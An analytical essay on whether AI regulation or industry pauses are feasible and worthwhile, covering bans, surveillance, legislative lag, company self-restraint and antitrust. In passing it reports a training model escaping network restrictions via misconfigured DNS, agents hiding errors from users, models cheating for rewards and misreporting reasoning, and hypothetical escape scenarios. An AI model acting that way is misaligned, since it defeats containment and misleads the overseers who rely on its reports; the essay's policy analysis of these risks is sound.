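Commercial development of a technology can stall while military development continues. The US Navy kept building reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers during the decades when American utilities ordered none. Angry voters could similarly stop commercial data centres while armed forces continued to develop AI in secret.

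Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict depends on governments believing that AI is worth the trouble. Heninger objects that politicians don't know this, only "that someone is telling them this". AI's contribution to American GDP so far is too small to compel governments to allow it. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that large, visible failures of AI systems could frighten people into action. Their verdict is most convincing when applied to a worldwide ban lasting several decades, which would have to survive the period when the economic gains became obvious. It is less convincing when applied to a ten-year ban or a ban in one country.

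### How much surveillance a ban would need

Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose predict that an indefinite ban would require a worldwide police state, partly because they expect training to get cheaper. If anyone could eventually build AGI on a personal computer, governments would have to monitor personal computers. Belrose thinks a world government strong enough to do that would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe. Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence in 2023 fell well short of that.

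Heninger answers that ordinary law enforcement can reach well beyond a country's borders. American prosecutors tried the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, who had moved his business to the Bahamas, and had football officials from several countries arrested in Switzerland. He also notes that governments already regulate many substances and objects without a police state, and sees no reason they couldn't regulate AI chips too.

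The length of the ban matters more than either side's general argument suggests. To enforce a ten-year ban, governments could concentrate on large data centres and new chips. Under Peter Barnett's plan, they would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored sites, track the output of chip factories, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would interview leading researchers about their work, which would be intrusive for the researchers but would hardly affect anyone else. Barnett thinks any pause of more than a few months would require limits on research. These limits would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

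A fifty-year ban is much harder to maintain because cheaper hardware alone could defeat it. If the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, it would fall about a millionfold, and a billion-dollar training run would cost about $1,000 even without better software. Chip makers may reach physical limits before then, and a ban would remove many of their richest customers. Either could slow the decline. If prices kept falling anyway, governments would have to build controls into ordinary computers or limit how powerful they could become. Either measure would go well beyond how governments regulate nuclear power, though it would fall short of monitoring everyone.

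Heninger and Matthew Barnett disagree less about this period than their language suggests. Barnett has accepted that existing institutions might sustain a fifty-year pause through a regulatory ratchet, though he thinks a 1,000-year pause would require something more dramatic.

Heninger doubts that a police state would last that long either. In his view, any institution survives only if each generation persuades the next to keep it, and force is a poor substitute for belief. A thousand years is about forty generations. If each had a 95% chance of keeping the ban, the ban would have only a 13% chance of surviving all forty. This is a good argument against relying on a police state, but it also applies to ordinary regulation, so no ban is likely to last 1,000 years.

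## Whether expected regulation is a reason to worry less

The more AI changes people's lives, the more limits they will probably demand, and governments may impose them. That would be a reason to worry somewhat less if the rules made AI safer and arrived in time, even if they didn't suppress it. Legal suppression of AI looks very unlikely before 2029.

### Barnett and the "inattentive humanity"

Matthew Barnett made the argument in late 2023. He had noticed that many stories of AI catastrophe rely on an assumption, usually unstated, that society will overlook the danger or do little about it. He called this "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". One example was a scenario by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another model tries to start a cult that will free it from its data centre, and a medical model hacks a large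 cluster of chips. Stefan Schubert, who had earlier named this tendency "sleepwalk bias", thought the scenario implausible, and Barnett agreed that people who had seen such things would act.

Barnett had three reasons to expect this. He thought most people don't want AI to upend their lives. He also thought they would see it coming, because AI would become powerful over several years and in public. Finally, governments could easily slow it at first by limiting data centres and chips. Politicians had already held hearings and a summit in 2023, and President Biden had signed an order on AI safety, although AI had barely affected the economy. Barnett expected them to do much more once its economic effects grew.

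He also forecast a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to watch a model in a simulation, for instance, or use a second model as a lie detector. He raised the range to 75–94% if transformative AI arrived before 2035. He didn't expect the first rules to be good enough, but thought regulators would tighten them as researchers showed how hard deception was to catch.

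Some readers thought Barnett was celebrating too early. One called the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park "super vague" and feared that governments would pass sensible rules with a huge gap for open models. The same reader argued that people worried about AI catastrophe deserved much of the credit for the new attention, so that attention was poor evidence of what society would do without them. Barnett thought the progress of language models had mattered more. He also saw little value in predicting what would happen if those people did nothing, since they would almost certainly do something.

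Three years later, his prediction about attention has held up better than his prediction about law. One of his main pieces of evidence, Biden's order, has been revoked, and no federal law has replaced it. When staff at AI companies issued warnings in November, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Even the companies now ask for rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety requirements and, until Congress passes them, supporting state laws.

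California and European Union laws also come closer to Barnett's forecast than one might expect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with both. It covers some models that OpenAI uses only internally, on the grounds that they might get around human oversight. But neither law requires developers to run the tests Barnett listed. His deadline is still eight years away, and I think the forecast looks at least as likely now as when he made it.

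He was also right to worry about badly designed rules. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that banned bypassing digital locks even when the copying itself was legal. Some say the law discouraged research on encryption. The bill to ban superintelligence could go wrong in a similar way, since its list of forbidden traits seems to cover models already on sale.

### A remedy that depends on worry

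The forecast of regulation doesn't make worry needless, because regulation depends partly on worried people. Voters have to demand the rules, and researchers have to find the evidence regulators need to decide what to require. If they all relaxed because of the forecast, regulation would become less likely.

The events of 2026 illustrate this. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that safety concerns went mainstream after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Coxon would not have given that warning if he had not been worried. The votes against data centres are a partial exception, because most of those voters were thinking about electricity and water, not extinction.

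Barnett wanted people to ask which problems others would solve anyway and to work on the rest, not to stop worrying. For example, he suspected that regulators would neglect the gradual drift of AI systems' values over the long term. His advice is good for someone choosing a career or a grant, but it affects where money should go more than whether to spend it. A $10 billion programme that removes a hundredth of the risk of catastrophe pays for itself if that risk is at least 1 in 8,000. If the risk would be 1% without regulation, and regulation removes nine tenths of it, the remaining 0.1% is still eight times that threshold.

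### Rules that come too late

Barnett expected people to encounter AI as it became powerful, but the public can't use the most powerful models now, and voters can't react to a model they have never heard of. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed a model that was noticeably better than its released ones at many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for programming and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described this as a normal part of research, and the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

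Legislatures are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than four years later. If the length of cyber tasks that models can do keeps doubling every 4.7 months, models will be able to do tasks about 14 times as long by the time a new law comes into force, even if the law takes only 18 months.

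Governments can move much faster when they already have the power to act, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. That is a reason to give officials emergency powers before they need them. Secrecy is easier to deal with. In the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, proposed that companies should have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, what goals and limits each system is supposed to have, and why they believe it has them. Outsiders could then at least see if those reasons were weak.

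### Rules that miss the danger

A local cap on data centres limits computing power but doesn't make any model safer. A company that can't build in one county may build in another, and the model it trains there will have the same faults. If enough places refused, AI would advance more slowly, which would give safety researchers more time. But a company short of chips might cut safety research before it cut training. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had paused many projects until it could move them to more secure systems, and it moved its safety and alignment work first, though no rule required it to.

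Politicians also tend to interpret warnings about AI as being about whatever already concerns them. Tabarrok recalls a 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local newspapers and for the country singer Garth Brooks. These are legitimate subjects for legislation, but strict laws on all of them could still leave a country with no protection against a model that deceives its developer.

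### Companies that slow down without a law

Companies can restrain themselves before a legislature acts, and in 2026 they sometimes did. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that its own safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, and noted that neither company was stopping.

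The second pause was more serious. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network restrictions through a badly configured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses, and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It now trains them without live internet access and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the company had already set AI agents to look for weaknesses in the few connections it had left open, and that they found a way through almost every one.

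The pause lasted eleven days, about 3% of a year, so OpenAI lost little of its lead over slower rivals. It also followed a definite fault that engineers could fix. The pause shows that a company will stop briefly when something has plainly gone wrong, but it is weak evidence about whether one would stop for a year because of a danger it couldn't measure.

Some staff now think a longer stop is necessary. In November, Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest models were safe to release. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted training to end, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The employees worried mainly about models that cheat to earn rewards or give misleading accounts of their reasoning. Two dozen anonymous sources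 can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, but the companies didn't dismiss these concerns. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the company had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security.

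A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) therefore asked the whole industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic would first let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would later try to include authoritarian countries. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk agreed with the essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. Withholding them would not reduce the danger inside the companies.

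Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that Amodei's essay and his rivals' public replies amounted to an illegal agreement to give customers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The plaintiffs treat the statement as an early sign of collusion, but it also fairly describes why voluntary restraint is difficult.

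American competition law distinguishes between working together on safety and agreeing to slow progress. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), two former senior competition officials think companies need no exemption to collaborate on safety, and the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint testing lawful. The firm thinks a pact to slow down would be much harder to defend because it resembles an agreement between rivals to produce less. No court has decided whether such a pact existed. Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026) reports that in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case.

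So companies may lose business if they slow down alone, and may break the law if they agree to slow down together. A government could remove both problems by imposing the same limit on everyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Trump did sign a voluntary agreement on self-regulation with the companies on 29 September, but it doesn't protect them from lawsuits like this one.

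### What fear could cost

Robin Hanson worries instead that frightened regulators could permanently block most of AI's benefits, as he believes they did with nuclear power. In early 2023, when ChatGPT was alarming many people, he objected to the argument that even a tiny risk of extinction justifies slowing AI down. That argument assumes humanity would get the same progress later, and Hanson thinks growth is more fragile than that.

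He also thinks AI will be easier to live with than pessimists expect. Managers and politicians already take more for themselves than the people they serve would like, and competition keeps this tolerable. He suggests that AI systems running businesses might take two or four times as much and people would still grow richer. A catastrophe would require one small AI project to outgrow the whole world economy while keeping its methods from rivals, and its aims would have to go badly wrong without its owners noticing. He thinks we know too little about future systems to prepare for them, just as nobody in 1500 could have worked out how to control a twentieth-century company. He would wait for concrete problems to appear before working on them.

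Some of those problems have now arrived. Hanson reassured readers that chatbots were very unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared. Today's agents do a growing share of AI research, and some have hidden their errors from the people using them. By his own standard, it is time for more work on control, although his case against slowing down doesn't depend on that standard.

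In CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, James Lewis makes a related complaint about rules based on predicted harm. He blames European regulation for France and Germany growing at a quarter of the rate of the United States and China. This blames technology rules for far too much, since China started out much poorer and had more room to catch up. His more modest point, that compliance costs keep small companies out, is easier to believe.

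Tabarrok goes further and argues that regulation could make AI more dangerous. Politicians have little reason to protect most victims of a global catastrophe, who would live abroad or in the future and can't vote for them, but they have strong reasons to want better weapons. He expects governments to restrict civilian AI while their armed forces develop it quickly, as happened with nuclear technology. He thinks even a successful campaign for safety could backfire. American environmentalists won a powerful law in 1970 that requires reviews of major projects, and it now delays solar and wind farms while oil and gas projects have exemptions.

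His argument is strongest on military AI, which most proposed rules don't cover, and weaker as a defence of leaving matters to companies. Tabarrok points out that a retiring farmer won't ruin the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has no such incentive. But an AI company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, however many other people are harmed, so the share price can't reflect the full harm of a catastrophe.

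Kokotajlo replied that people who want regulation know it often fails, and compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo was less sure. He thought the strictest proposals had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, either through totalitarianism or because governments might be worse than companies at aligning AI.

### How much a pause would have to achieve

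Kokotajlo and Barnett tried to work out when a one-year pause would be worthwhile. Suppose advanced AI, if it goes well, would soon prevent nearly all deaths from disease and old age. About 0.7% of the world's population died each year before the pandemic, so that share of humanity would die because of a year's delay. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the pause would have to reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile.

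Kokotajlo thinks a pause at about the time companies reach AGI would reduce the total risk by more than ten percentage points. Barnett estimates that risk at not much higher than 10%, so he thinks hardly anything could reduce it that much. He finds it plausible that a pause could achieve a smaller reduction, but he is sceptical of people's explanations of how it would help.

Hanson's worry raises the bar. If there is a chance *q* that a one-year pause turns into thirty more years of suppression, the expected delay is 1 + 30*q* years, and the pause is worthwhile only if

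reduction in risk > 0.7% × (1 + 30*q*)

The pause has to remove 1.75 percentage points of risk if the chance of this happening is 5%, and 4.9 points if the chance is 20%. The formula leaves out any extra safety from the longer delay, as well as the interests of future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from a delay. The required reduction should also be much smaller for someone who doubts that AI will cure ageing. Even so, the formula shows the value of an automatic end date, which makes *q* much smaller.

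### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society to cope with harm than restrict who can have powerful AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the first approach resilience and the second nonproliferation. Nonproliferation includes export controls, licences to build models and bans on open models.

They think restriction is brittle. If only a few companies may build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on each model, and a single flaw will affect them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the access that good safety research needs. And if someone stole or leaked a restricted model, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few of the other defences that a resilient society would already have.

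They don't expect a compromise to resolve the disagreement. Open models help defenders and spread power more widely, which is valuable if the main danger comes from people, but wide access makes the danger worse if it comes mainly from a superintelligent system that escapes control. Resilience, unlike restriction, is also worth much less against a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover.

### Policies that suit either forecast

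Governments can do a lot without settling the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions were wrong. The table applies this test to several policies, including two that fail it.

| Policy | If AI is powerful and law doesn't stop it | If AI's effects are modest | If law suppresses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Officials learn of dangerous behaviour sooner | Officials learn of ordinary failures, such as faulty medical tools | Staff can report secret projects |
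| Public reports on unreleased models | Voters learn what companies have before they feel its effects | Companies do some extra paperwork | Inspectors have records to check |
| Secure networks and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials | Fewer attacks succeed | The same defences stop human criminals | Society is better protected if the rules fail |
| Research on controlling AI | Developers may avoid a disaster | Customers get more reliable agents | Developers are better prepared if the rules lapse |
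| Open release of the strongest models | Criminals get them too, and nobody can recall them | Competition and research benefit | Existing copies make the rules harder to enforce |
| A long ban on training | Risk falls while the ban holds, if other countries join | People lose AI's benefits for little gain | The ban is already in place |

The first four policies are a small burden compared with a ban, and people on both sides already support some of them. Kokotajlo's minimal proposal is a form of public reporting, and Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Independent evaluators inside AI companies would also be useful in every case, if they could publish their findings.

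Emergency powers are harder to classify because they are valuable if a model suddenly becomes dangerous, but a government could also abuse them to punish a company it disliked. An expiry date and a right to a hearing, as in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce the risk of abuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open models cautiously for now and be ready to change course. That works for funding and procurement, which a government can stop, but less well for the release of a particular model, because people will keep their copies whatever the government decides later. Developers could instead test their strongest models with selected defenders for a few months before publishing them, which would delay the benefits of openness but leave time to find a serious danger.
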